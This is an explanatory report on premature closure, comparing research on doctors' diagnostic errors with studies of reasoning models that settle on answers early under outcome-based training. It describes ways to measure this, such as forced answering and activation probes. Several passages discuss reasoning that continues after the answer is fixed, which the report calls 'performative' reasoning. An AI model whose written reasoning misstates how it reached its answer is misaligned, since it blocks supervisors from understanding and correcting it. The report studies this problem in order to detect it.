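# Premature closure in reasoning models and whether training rewards it

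## What does premature closure mean for a doctor and for a reasoning model?

Premature closure is the error of settling on a conclusion before the evidence or reasoning justifies it. The term comes from medicine, where it describes a doctor who accepts a diagnosis too soon and stops looking for another. Researchers now also apply it to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long line of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct final answers regardless of the reasoning before them, which raises the question of whether the training encourages models to settle too early.

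A hospital case shows the medical error. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) discusses a 44-year-old man who came in with two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy pointed to vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis, gave him steroids and a drug that suppresses the immune system, and discharged him once he improved. Over the next months he felt well, but repeated scans showed the masses growing. Nobody revisited the diagnosis, which had gradually gone from provisional to certain in the notes and in the doctors' minds. Four months after his first visit he returned, disoriented and struggling to speak and to understand speech. A second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

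Newman-Toker does not fault the doctors for starting with vasculitis. It explained all the recent symptoms, and it carries a risk of stroke, so treating it at once made sense. The error came later, when the doctors kept to their diagnosis as the scans began to count against it. They also probably read too much into the man's improvement, since steroids also bring relief when a tumour has caused swelling in the brain.

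The model's version of the error is easiest to see in Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The solver must combine a few given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to reach a target, using each number exactly once. Suppose the numbers are 7, 4, 10 and 5 and the target is 41. Most people would use trial and error. They might try 10×5+7+4, which makes 61, then 10×4+7−5, which makes 42, and eventually find 7×5+10−4, which makes 41.

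In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use Countdown to study models that have an answer ready before doing any such work. *When Reasoning Models Decide Before They Think* (2026), a podcast episode about that paper with an AI-written script, recounts one attempt at the 41 puzzle. Confidence here means how often the model gives the same answer when its chain of thought is repeatedly interrupted and it has to answer at once. The model was 95% confident before it had written down any combination. It then wrote out 10×5+7+4, noted that this makes 61, and remained at 95%. It finished with 7×5+10−4, a correct answer that its written working had not produced. Gai and colleagues contrast this pattern with a chain of thought in which confidence climbs from 12% to 99% as the model derives the answer.

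The doctors lacked evidence that another biopsy could have provided, whereas the model had all the facts it needed but had not worked through them. Models can also lack evidence, for instance when a patient describes a symptom to a chatbot but leaves out relevant details. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) focuses on this kind of case. It defines premature closure in a language model as inappropriate commitment under uncertainty, meaning that the model gives an answer or a recommendation when it would be safer to ask for more information, decline, or send the person to someone who can help. This report uses a wider definition that covers both missing evidence and missing reasoning.

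### Three forms of the error

In the hospital case, the doctors stopped searching for another diagnosis, stopped revising the one they had in response to new scans, and became surer than the evidence allowed. In a model, these faults can occur separately, so a measurement that detects one may miss the others.

Early stopping means ending the reasoning when more reasoning would have raised the chance of a correct answer. For example, a model might try 10×5+7+4 and get 61, try 10×4+7−5 and get 42, and then submit 42 with a note that the answer is almost certainly wrong. This model's only fault is that it stopped a few attempts short of the solution. Its answer changed as it worked, so it had not committed early, and its stated confidence was about right.

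Early commitment means settling on an answer early in the chain of thought, so that the later text no longer affects it. The 95% attempt is an example. That model did not stop too early, because its answer was already correct and more reasoning could not have improved it. It was not necessarily overconfident either, since 95% is the right confidence if it solves 95 out of 100 puzzles of this kind.

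Overconfidence is confidence higher than the share of answers that are correct. A model might work through the combinations, arrive late at 4×7+10+5, miscalculate it as 41 instead of 43, make the same mistake when checking, and report 95% confidence. It committed late, and more of the same reasoning would not have helped. One such answer is weak evidence of overconfidence, since a model that is right 95% of the time is still wrong once in twenty. But if the model reports 95% confidence on each of a hundred puzzles and solves only sixty, it is overconfident.

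An early answer is not always premature. One puzzle in the appendix to Gai and colleagues' paper is to make 4 from four ones. A model that has 1+1+1+1 ready before it writes anything has closed the question early, but not prematurely, because there was nothing to work out. It doesn't need a chain of thought to get this puzzle right. *Chain-of-Probe* (2024) calls the general pattern early answering and examines whether a chain of thought is still necessary when the model already has its answer.

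The 41 puzzle is a less clear case. It would fit the easier of the two difficulty settings that Gai and colleagues use for training, with four numbers no larger than 10 and a target no larger than 50. If a model can produce a correct expression nineteen times in twenty without written working, its early answer is reliable and there is no reason to delay it. But the text that follows is still misleading, because it looks like a search and a reader would naturally suppose that the search had found the answer. Whether an answer came too soon to be reliable is therefore a separate question from whether the chain of thought accurately describes where the answer came from.

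### How a model learns from its final answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a set of weighted possibilities. Given the same puzzle twice, it may therefore write different chains of thought and reach different answers. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The model writes several complete responses to a question, called rollouts, and a scoring rule gives each one a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

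The scoring rule could be based on each step of the reasoning, but people or a second model would have to grade the steps, and Gai and colleagues point out that such grades are scarce and expensive. Developers have instead largely relied on an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. When an automatic check of the answer supplies this reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers.

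Countdown answers can also be checked automatically. In the experiments of Gai and colleagues, a short program reads the last expression that the model has marked as its answer. The reward is 1 if the expression equals the target and uses each given number exactly once, and 0 otherwise. A near miss such as 42 therefore earns 0, the same as 61. The program does not evaluate the chain of thought.

A widely used RLVR algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares each rollout with the others that the model produced for the same question, and turns the comparison into a number called the advantage:

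A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose that a model produces four rollouts for the 41 puzzle:

| What the rollout contains | Final expression | Value | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search that leads to the answer | 7×5+10−4 | 41 | 1 | +1 |
| An answer fixed at the start, then attempts that play no part in it | 7×5+10−4 | 41 | 1 | +1 |
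| Two attempts, then a guess | 10×4+7−5 | 42 | 0 | −1 |
| A long search with an arithmetical slip | 4×7+10+5 | 43 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1 for the correct rollouts and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1 for the wrong ones. The algorithm makes the tokens of the correct rollouts more probable and those of the wrong rollouts less probable. It also limits the size of each update and penalizes drifting too far from the original model.

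Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Within one group, a search that helped produce the answer therefore gets as much credit as one that played no part in it, and a long, careful attempt with one slip is penalised as much as a hasty wrong guess. Over many groups, training can still favour the better kind of reasoning if it is correct more often, so the shared advantage does not by itself show that training favours early commitment or early stopping.

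The size of the advantage also depends on how rare success is. If only one of the four rollouts had been correct, the mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, giving the correct rollout an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. A lone correct rollout on a hard question, even a lucky guess, is therefore reinforced more strongly than a correct rollout on a question that the model solves half the time. When all four rollouts are correct, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

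### Calibration

Newman-Toker suggested that doctors record how certain they are of each diagnosis, for example as a percentage, and track how those ratings compare with what patients turn out to have. He wanted to improve their calibration, the match between how confident they are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated doctor who is 80% sure of each of fifty diagnoses is right about forty times.

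The same idea applies to models once there is a way to measure their confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) groups the existing methods into three classes: computing confidence from the probabilities of the model's output tokens, asking the model to state its confidence as a number, and sampling several outputs to see how much they agree. These methods can give different numbers for the same answer, so any claim that a model is overconfident depends on the method used.

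A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring its sign, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

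Say a model answers twenty puzzles. On ten of them it reports 90% confidence and gets six right, a gap of 0.30. On the other ten it reports 50% and also gets six right, a gap of 0.10. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

This number doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The model in the example is overconfident when it reports 90% and slightly underconfident when it reports 50%, and both gaps add to the error. Ma and colleagues therefore also report a positive calibration error, which includes only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. In the example it is 0.15. They also warn that the ECE can fall during training simply because accuracy improves. If a model reports 95% on everything while its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its ECE drops from 0.35 to 0.15, even though it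 still reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

A model that reports 60% confidence on every question and gets 60% of them right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. ECE is also calculated only from the answers and the confidence attached to them, so it can't show whether the model settled on those answers in its first sentence or its last.

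### Why it matters

People act on confident answers, often because they cannot check them. Ma and colleagues point out that in healthcare, law and finance, an overconfident model can mislead users about how reliable it is. The problem is sharper in education. Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Temporalizing Confidence* that a learner may lack the expertise to assess the steps of a model's reasoning, and so cannot catch an error that a teacher would. In medicine, where a harmful reply may at first seem helpful, Handler and colleagues worry about a model that reassures a patient whose symptoms call for urgent care.

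Early commitment raises another concern, even when the answers are right. People who supervise models read their chains of thought to see how they reach their answers and to notice when a model is relying on something it should not. This works only to the extent that the written reasoning helped produce the answer. Gai and colleagues argue that once the answer is fixed, the remaining tokens cannot causally shape it. A supervisor could then read the whole chain of thought and still not learn why the model answered as it did.

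One of their examples comes from a test of common sense. The question is what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, and one of the options is "go to jail". In its chain of thought, the model sensibly reasons that murder does not prevent a person from going to jail and probably causes it. It then rejects the other options on weak grounds and answers "go to jail". The transcript would read the same whether the answer was fixed from the start and the reasoning could not change it, or the model actually relied on its reasoning, rejected all five options and picked one anyway.

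## What has research on medical diagnosis found about premature closure?

Medical researchers have studied premature closure for about forty years. A doctor's notes seldom show when the doctor settled on a diagnosis, which is much the same difficulty that someone reading a model's chain of thought faces. Most researchers have therefore inferred closure from indirect evidence, such as a list of the patient's problems written with too much confidence, a reviewer's reconstruction of a past error, or the time a student spends reading a case. They broadly agree that doctors often conclude more than the evidence supports, but disagree about whether premature closure causes many wrong diagnoses or is mainly a label that reviewers give them afterwards.

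### From problem lists to a leading cause of error

In *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning* (1985), Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini asked physicians, residents (doctors training in a specialty) and medical students to read three case abstracts and write a complete, precise list of each patient's problems. Such a list should claim no more than the findings support. For example, a doctor who knows only that a patient's haemoglobin is low should write "anaemia", not "iron-deficiency anaemia". The participants often concluded more than the findings supported, and raters agreed well on when they had done so. Physicians seemed to make the error as often as students.

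In *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986) then looked for the error in real records. They checked 35 cases of iron-deficiency anaemia against a computer-based algorithm and judged the diagnostic conclusion unjustified in 24. Other physicians had readily accepted these conclusions, which influenced decisions about tests and treatment. Both papers compare a conclusion with the evidence for it, so a correct guess could still count as premature.

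Later researchers treated premature closure as one of many cognitive biases. Pat Croskerry, a professor of emergency medicine, listed biases that might mislead doctors, and the medical literature now describes at least 38. A teaching list from Columbia University distinguishes premature closure from anchoring, which is fixing on features of the patient's first presentation and failing to adjust to later information.

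The term "premature closure" owes much of its standing to *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), which reviewed 100 cases in which internists missed a diagnosis, delayed it or got it wrong. The cases were found through voluntary reports, quality assurance work and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. They came from five academic centres, according to a physician's blog post about the paper, *Medical errors and role of premature closure* (2005). Ninety of the errors involved injury, and 33 patients died.

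Graber and his colleagues read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and noted every factor that had contributed to each error. They judged seven cases to be nobody's fault and counted 548 factors in the other 93, about six per case. System faults, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of the errors, and faults in the doctor's thinking contributed to 74%. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* explains that the coding scheme divides these cognitive errors into faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis, which covers mistakes in processing or verifying the information. Faulty knowledge was uncommon, and the most common single cause was premature closure, which Graber's team defines as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis.

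*The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* (2023) describes closure differently, as deciding without gathering enough information to rule out other causes. A doctor who orders every relevant test but never thinks of a second explanation for the results has closed prematurely under the 2005 definition, but arguably not under this one.

A larger problem is that the review contains no correct diagnoses for comparison. Suppose doctors stop at the first plausible diagnosis for 800 of 1,000 patients and consider further diagnoses for the other 200, and are wrong 5% of the time either way. They would make 40 errors after stopping early and 10 after looking further. A review of those 50 errors would find early stopping in 80% of them, even though stopping early did not raise the risk of error.

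Later papers sometimes omit such caveats. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (Sarvari and Al-fagih, 2025) states as a general fact that 75% of diagnostic errors are cognitive and that premature closure is among the most common causes.

### Judging closure in hindsight

A reviewer who knows that a diagnosis was wrong may see haste in notes that would otherwise look reasonable. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight accounts of a doctor working through a case and pick out, from a list, the biases they saw. In half of the accounts the outcome implied that the doctor was right, and in the other half that the doctor was wrong. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong.

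They also could not agree on which biases were present. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

The reviewers in the 2005 study knew that every case involved an error, so hindsight may have inflated their count of premature closure. Voytovich and colleagues reported much better agreement among raters, perhaps because their raters could compare a written list with the findings in the case instead of guessing what a doctor had been thinking.

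Researchers can limit hindsight bias by reviewing cases whether or not anything went wrong. A Dutch team did this with the records of successive patients who had come to hospital short of breath. They found no causal role for cognitive biases, but they found signs that insufficient knowledge had led to poor decisions.

### How an early diagnosis could steer what follows

Doctors form hypotheses very early, and usually with good reason. Gruppen and colleagues found that primary care physicians had the correct diagnosis in 78% of cases from the patient's main complaint alone. An early hypothesis is a problem only if it stops the doctor from looking further or changes how the doctor interprets later findings.

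Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, measured how doctors read new findings once they favour a diagnosis. They gave 102 physicians three written cases, each with two competing diagnoses. In one, the patient's chest pain could come from the heart or from the muscles and bones. Each case opened with findings that favoured one of the diagnoses. The physicians then rated a series of neutral findings, which supported both diagnoses equally, and updated their opinion after each one. Another 36 physicians rated the same findings in random order and outside the cases, so they had no chance to develop a favourite. Their average ratings served as the baseline:

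distortion = physician's rating − average baseline rating

The physicians read neutral findings as support for the diagnosis they already preferred, and the effect grew with the strength of their belief. Those with more than ten years in practice distorted the findings toward their leading diagnosis by an average of 1.04 points on a 21-point scale, compared with 1.78 points for the others.

In the last case, the physicians also saw findings that opposed the opening ones. Of those who had initially leaned towards the diagnosis the opening suggested, 56% stayed with it, which looks like premature closure. But in two later experiments with the same cases, the latest findings counted for more than the first. Researchers chose at random which diagnosis the opening would favour, and by the end of the last case all the physicians had seen the same findings in different orders. If order made no difference,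 as many should have finished with the opening diagnosis as with its competitor. About a third finished with the opening diagnosis and 54% with the competitor.

The doctors in these later experiments still distorted the evidence, mostly by playing down support for the competing diagnosis. Distortion therefore does not necessarily prevent a doctor from changing diagnosis. The experiments also gave the doctors every finding, so they could not show when a doctor would have stopped asking questions.

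Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for a form of premature closure in which the reader of a scan finds one abnormality and overlooks another. Berbaum and colleagues demonstrated it by adding artificial nodules to lung images. Some radiologists identified one lesion but missed a second.

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe closure more directly by measuring reading time. They reasoned that students would read the rest of a case faster if a misleading clue made them settle on a diagnosis early, and more slowly if it left them torn between two. Fifty-eight medical students each diagnosed twelve written cases, some with a misleading clue at the beginning, some with one at the end, and some with none. In one case, a patient with cirrhosis of the liver had previously had surgery for prostate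 cancer, which might suggest that the cancer had returned.

| Position of the misleading finding | Average accuracy | Errors matching the misleading finding | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 13% | 0.49 seconds |
| Beginning | 11% | 33% | 0.44 seconds |
| End | 17% | 30% | 0.46 seconds |

Students read about 11% faster when the misleading finding came first than when there was none. When it came last, their reading time did not differ significantly from cases without one. The authors interpret this as premature closure, though they concede that the students may have kept reading mainly to confirm their first idea. The authors may also have encouraged closure by instructing students to work as quickly as possible and telling them that first impressions are often correct.

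Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, objects that bias isn't needed to explain the loss of accuracy. To the student, the misleading finding is evidence like any other, and a rational reasoner should respond to it. Suppose the other findings favour cirrhosis over returning cancer by 10 to 1, but a history of prostate cancer is 20 times as common among patients whose cancer has returned as among patients with cirrhosis. By Bayes' rule, learning of that history changes the odds to 10 to 20 and lowers the probability of cirrhosis from 91% to 33%, so even a perfect reasoner would choose the wrong diagnosis.

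This calculation gives the same result wherever the finding appears. That fits the accuracy figures fairly well, because the difference between 11% and 17% was not statistically significant. The calculation does not by itself explain why students read faster after an early misleading finding. But reading faster may still be rational, since a reader with good grounds for a conclusion has less reason to dwell on the remaining details. Al Essa and colleagues blame the misleading information and a lack of knowledge, and regard closure as a consequence of students' confidence in a wrong hypothesis.

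### Confidence that barely falls on hard cases

If doctors use their confidence to decide when to stop looking, it needs to fall when the diagnosis is likely to be wrong. An online experiment with 118 general internists in the United States suggests that it may hardly fall. The internists diagnosed two easier and two harder cases, receiving the history, then the physical examination findings, then the test results. They were correct on 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

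*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (2019) reports that the researchers had expected accuracy and confidence to fall together. More confident internists also asked for fewer additional tests, which links overconfidence to stopping the search. The size of the gap between confidence and accuracy may be partly due to the choice of cases, since only two were hard and almost everyone got them wrong.

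In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023), interns' average accuracy fell from 65% on easy cases to 40% on difficult ones, while their average confidence fell from 6.3 to 5.4. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* and found little evidence of good calibration at any level of experience, though some of the studies reported underconfidence. Experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence in response.

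Doctors also have only a weak sense of when they need help. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy among internal medicine residents*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) asked residents whether they wanted to consult other resources during a diagnosis. Residents wanted to in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, but the difference was not statistically significant.

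### Haste or missing knowledge?

Sherbino and colleagues found that correct diagnoses took less time than incorrect ones, the opposite of what we would expect if doctors go wrong because they settle too quickly. This doesn't show that speed is harmless, because easy cases are both quicker to diagnose and easier to get right. Experiments that change how long doctors take are more informative. In several of these, participants told to be thorough were no more accurate than those told to go as fast as they could. Extreme time pressure did increase errors among novices, although it may also have made them anxious.

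Norman and others who doubt the bias account think knowledge matters more. A doctor who has never learned what distinguishes two similar diseases will not find the right answer by thinking longer. In one comparison, family physicians were worse than residents at gathering and interpreting data, yet made more accurate diagnoses because they started with better hypotheses.

This seems to contradict the 2005 review, which found faulty knowledge to be uncommon. Part of the disagreement may arise because reviewers often can't tell from a record why a doctor never considered the correct disease. The doctor may have stopped too soon or may not have known enough to think of it.

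Trials of remedies provide a better test, and their results mostly favour giving doctors relevant knowledge over warning them about bias. Three trials taught medical students or residents to recognise cognitive biases, and none improved their diagnoses. Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011) proposed a general checklist to make doctors reflect and specific checklists of diagnoses they must not miss. In a trial that compared similar tools, a checklist of questions about biased thinking had no significant benefit, but a list of 25 possible diagnoses for the case improved accuracy.

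Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues developed a more structured remedy called deliberate reflection. The doctor returns to the case, writes down its features, and marks any that do not fit the working diagnosis. The doctor then lists other likely diagnoses, checks the evidence for and against each, and changes the diagnosis if necessary. In one experiment, this kind of analysis helped residents only on complex cases and students only on simple ones, probably because the residents needed no help with the simple cases and the students knew too little to work out the complex ones. A large trial of a similar method found no overall effect, possibly because its instructions did not require participants to look for features that supported other diagnoses.

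Most of these experiments told participants when to reflect, but doctors in a hospital would often have to notice for themselves that a case needs another look. Monteiro and colleagues tested this by letting residents diagnose cases quickly and then choose which ones to review, much like a diagnostic time-out, in which a doctor pauses to reconsider. The residents had some sense of where they had gone wrong, since they had taken longer over those cases and were more likely to review them. But they changed the diagnosis in only 8% of the cases they had misdiagnosed, and their overall accuracy barely improved.

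Feedback had a similarly limited effect on the interns' calibration, measured by R², the share of the variation in accuracy that confidence accounts for. On easy cases, R² was 0.06 without feedback and reached 0.22 with the most effective kind. On difficult cases, it was at most 0.02 with or without feedback.

### Which explanations could apply to models?

Doctors often learn late, or never, that a diagnosis was wrong. Newman-Toker notes the long delay between a diagnostic error and its discovery, and Aiyer and colleagues point out that clinicians who hear nothing may carry on as if they had received good news. Lack of feedback cannot explain premature closure that a model learns during RLVR, because the model receives a reward for every rollout. This feedback is prompt but narrow, like telling a doctor after each patient whether the diagnosis was right but nothing about the reasoning. Training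 experiments are needed to determine whether such feedback discourages or encourages premature closure.

Time pressure on doctors has a closer counterpart in model training. The physician who blogged about the 2005 review observed that its doctors probably had reasonable time with their patients, unlike colleagues elsewhere who saw someone new every five to ten minutes. Developers can put a model under similar pressure with a length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer responses. They can also train otherwise identical models with and without the penalty and compare when each settles on an answer. This comparison would be cleaner than one hospitals could easily arrange.

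Hindsight will affect anyone who labels chains of thought as premature after seeing whether the answer was correct. Researchers can hide the outcome from the labellers or, like Zwaan and colleagues, pair comparable reasoning with different outcomes and measure how much the labels change. They also need to include correct answers in the sample, just as a review of medical errors needs to include correct diagnoses.

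The dispute over whether haste or missing knowledge causes errors is easier to settle for models than for doctors. When a model gets a question wrong, researchers can make it continue reasoning, or give it a missing fact, and see which corrects the answer. The distinction matters for the medical failures that Handler and colleagues call premature closure, because the model may need to ask for information that it can't work out by reasoning.

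Psychological explanations of premature closure in doctors transfer less easily to models. Some attribute it to mental shortcuts that people need because they can hold only a little information in mind at once, and a model's limits may be quite different. The human experiments also can't show how rewards affect a model, since none trained doctors on thousands of cases while rewarding only the final diagnosis. Nor can researchers repeatedly return a doctor to the same point in a case and ask for a fresh answer, as Gai and colleagues did with models.

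## How can one tell when a model has settled on an answer?

Researchers can interrupt a model and ask for its answer, but it will usually give one whether or not it had settled on one. They therefore also examine the model's internal activity and the text it writes. Any of these methods can suggest that a model has settled on an answer when it has not.

### Forced answering

In forced answering, researchers cut the chain of thought short, add a marker that ends the reasoning, and supply the opening words of an answer for the model to complete. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, do this with multiple-choice questions and record the probability the model gives each letter. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut after every sentence and take the model's most probable answer. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) cuts every 30 tokens,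 samples five short answers, and records how many match the answer the model eventually gave.

Sampling a model's answer repeatedly can reveal uncertainty that isn't visible from its most probable answer alone. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 40% and options B and C 30% each. Its most probable answer is A every time, which looks settled, but only about 40% of sampled answers would be A. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar spread on forecasting questions. On 67% of the questions, the forced answer matched the model's usual answer after reasoning. But the model still spread probability across several candidates, and reasoning mostly made the leading one more probable.

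Researchers also disagree about what a forced answer should match. Most compare it with the model's own final answer, but *Drop the Act* (2026) places the commitment point at the first cut where the forced answer is correct. If a model has 10×4+7−5 ready from the start of the 41 puzzle and eventually submits it, the model committed at once by the first definition but never committed by the second, because the expression equals 42. Gai and colleagues use the model's own answer for existing benchmarks and the correct answer for their Countdown and training experiments, partly because a program can already check whether those answers are correct.

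The main weakness of forced answering is that asking for an answer can create the commitment it is supposed to detect. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the words they add push the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating.

Cutting the reasoning text can also make a model look less settled than it is. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a model that decides whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Cutting its reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, while substituting neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without its usual reasoning, the model tends to speak up almost every time, so some of the changes came from the broken format rather than the lost content.

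Even a limit on response length can distort the result. In the first experiment in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), 31 of the 35 reasoning responses that showed no commitment had reached the 1,024-token limit before giving an answer. Reasoning appeared to make the model less likely to commit to a wrong answer, but this benefit disappeared with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

### The confidence trajectory

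Gai and colleagues build a confidence trajectory from forced answers across a whole chain of thought. After the model finishes, they cut the chain at eleven evenly spaced checkpoints, from 0% to 100% of its length, sample several forced answers at each, and record the share that match the model's final answer.

To classify a chain, they calculate the Spearman rank correlation between these eleven shares and the order of the checkpoints. The correlation is 1 if every share is higher than the one before, and near 0 if there is no overall trend. By default, they call a chain prematurely confident if the correlation is below 0.4 and progressively confident otherwise.

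A rank correlation registers whether confidence rises, but not how high it is. Gai and colleagues also use a second measure that does take the level into account. It multiplies the shares at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5 and adds the results, so a higher score means that more of the confidence came early. Four invented trajectories show how the measures behave:

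| Trajectory | Rank correlation | Label | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0% to 100% | 1.00 | Progressive | −0.70 |
| Rises steadily from 90% to 100% | 1.00 | Progressive | −0.07 |
| 10% at the start, 100% at every later checkpoint | 0.50 | Progressive | −0.45 |
| Alternates between 20% and 10%, then 100% at the last checkpoint | 0.15 | Premature | −0.40 |

The second model gets the same label as the first, even though it was nearly certain before it wrote anything. The fourth counts as premature despite settling only at the very end. The weighted score identifies the second trajectory but barely distinguishes the third from the fourth, although the third model settled in the first tenth of its text and the fourth in the last tenth. Rank correlation is undefined for a perfectly flat trajectory.

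Such shapes may be uncommon in practice. Gai and colleagues report that the two measures agree on more than 87% of chains, and a comparison between large groups can hold even if some labels are wrong. But a label is weak evidence about any single chain, so the trajectory itself is worth examining.

### Probes on the model's activations

As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as the option the model will finally choose. Unlike forced answering, using a probe does not change the model's text.

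Boppana and colleagues trained probes on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, cut at random lengths. A probe that used the activations at a single token identified the model's final choice among four options only 32% of the time. One that used all the tokens up to the cut reached 88%, which suggests that information about the answer is concentrated at particular tokens. When they trained the same kind of probe on random labels, its accuracy fell to 28%, so the probe had not succeeded just because it was flexible enough to fit anything.

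A probe can predict an outcome well without detecting a settled answer. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a mathematics problem. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe had an AUC of 0.84, meaning that, given one problem the model would solve and one it would fail, the probe gave the first a higher score 84% of the time.

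David sees this as a sign that the model assesses its own chances early. But half of the problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. A probe that could only tell the two halves apart would score about 0.77. David's probe also did better than chance within each half, but problems within a half differ in difficulty too. Predicting success is also different from detecting an answer, since a teacher may be fairly sure that a student will solve a problem the student has not yet read.

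Mendi and Bent control for clues in the question by training another classifier on the words alone. Before the model had reasoned, their activation probe scored 0.66 and the word classifier 0.63, so there was little sign of a decision beyond what the words predicted. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.98. That would fit a decision formed during the reasoning, but a probe at the end of a chain may partly pick up what the model has just written.

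A probe may also pick up what the model is about to write, which a researcher who looks only at that moment could easily mistake for a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined the token just before a model first named a wrong candidate, before it had named its final answer. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would mention and another to predict its final answer. On a synthetic reasoning task with Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%) and the second 22.1% (chance was 18.6%). The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it.

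Han and colleagues also found a case where this explanation fails. When Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions, probes predicted its final answer much better than the next option it would mention, even before it had mentioned any option. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so the probe was not just solving the questions. The two experiments differ in the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe, and the authors can't tell which difference reversed the result. Future studies could train probes for both the final answer and the next option at the same positions.

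### Reading the text

A second language model can label an unfinished chain of thought with the answer the first model seems to favour. Boppana and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash for this. They tell it not to solve the question, warn it that discussing an option is not the same as preferring it, and let it reply "N/A" if the text gives no clear indication.

A reader that sees only the model's written reasoning can detect a commitment only if it shows in the text. If activation probes and forced answers identify the final answer long before the reader does, Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning performative, because the model continues as if it were still deciding. Part of that gap comes from the method, because they instruct the reader to be cautious, while the probes and forced answers must always name an option and get some right by luck. But the instructions cannot explain why the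 gap is large on one set of questions and small on another, since the reader had the same instructions for both.

A simpler method is to have a program extract every candidate answer the model mentions. This shows when an answer first appears in the text, which can be well before or after the model settles on it. In the 41 puzzle, the model wrote down 7×5+10−4 only at the end, although forced answering had suggested 95% confidence from the start. On multiple-choice questions, the model may instead mention an answer before settling on it. Han and colleagues had to abandon one experiment because Llama-3.1-8B went through the options from A to D and then stated its conclusion without a letter, so the next letter in the text reflected alphabetical order rather than the model's choice.

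### When the same answer keeps coming back

Some methods save computation by forcing a model to answer at regular intervals and stopping it once it has given the same answer several times. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested whether this agreement, which they call self-consensus, shows that a model has finished reasoning. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B write full solutions to problems from three mathematics benchmarks, running each model three times on each benchmark. They then forced answers at many points along the saved text. This could not affect the solutions, so they could compare each forced answer with the one the model eventually reached.

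One problem has the answer −24/25. The model gave 0 the first 27 times Mo and colleagues forced an answer, through almost half of its chain of thought, and then worked out the correct answer. Another problem asks what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. For more than two thirds of the chain, the forced answer was the letter D, although the problem is not multiple choice.

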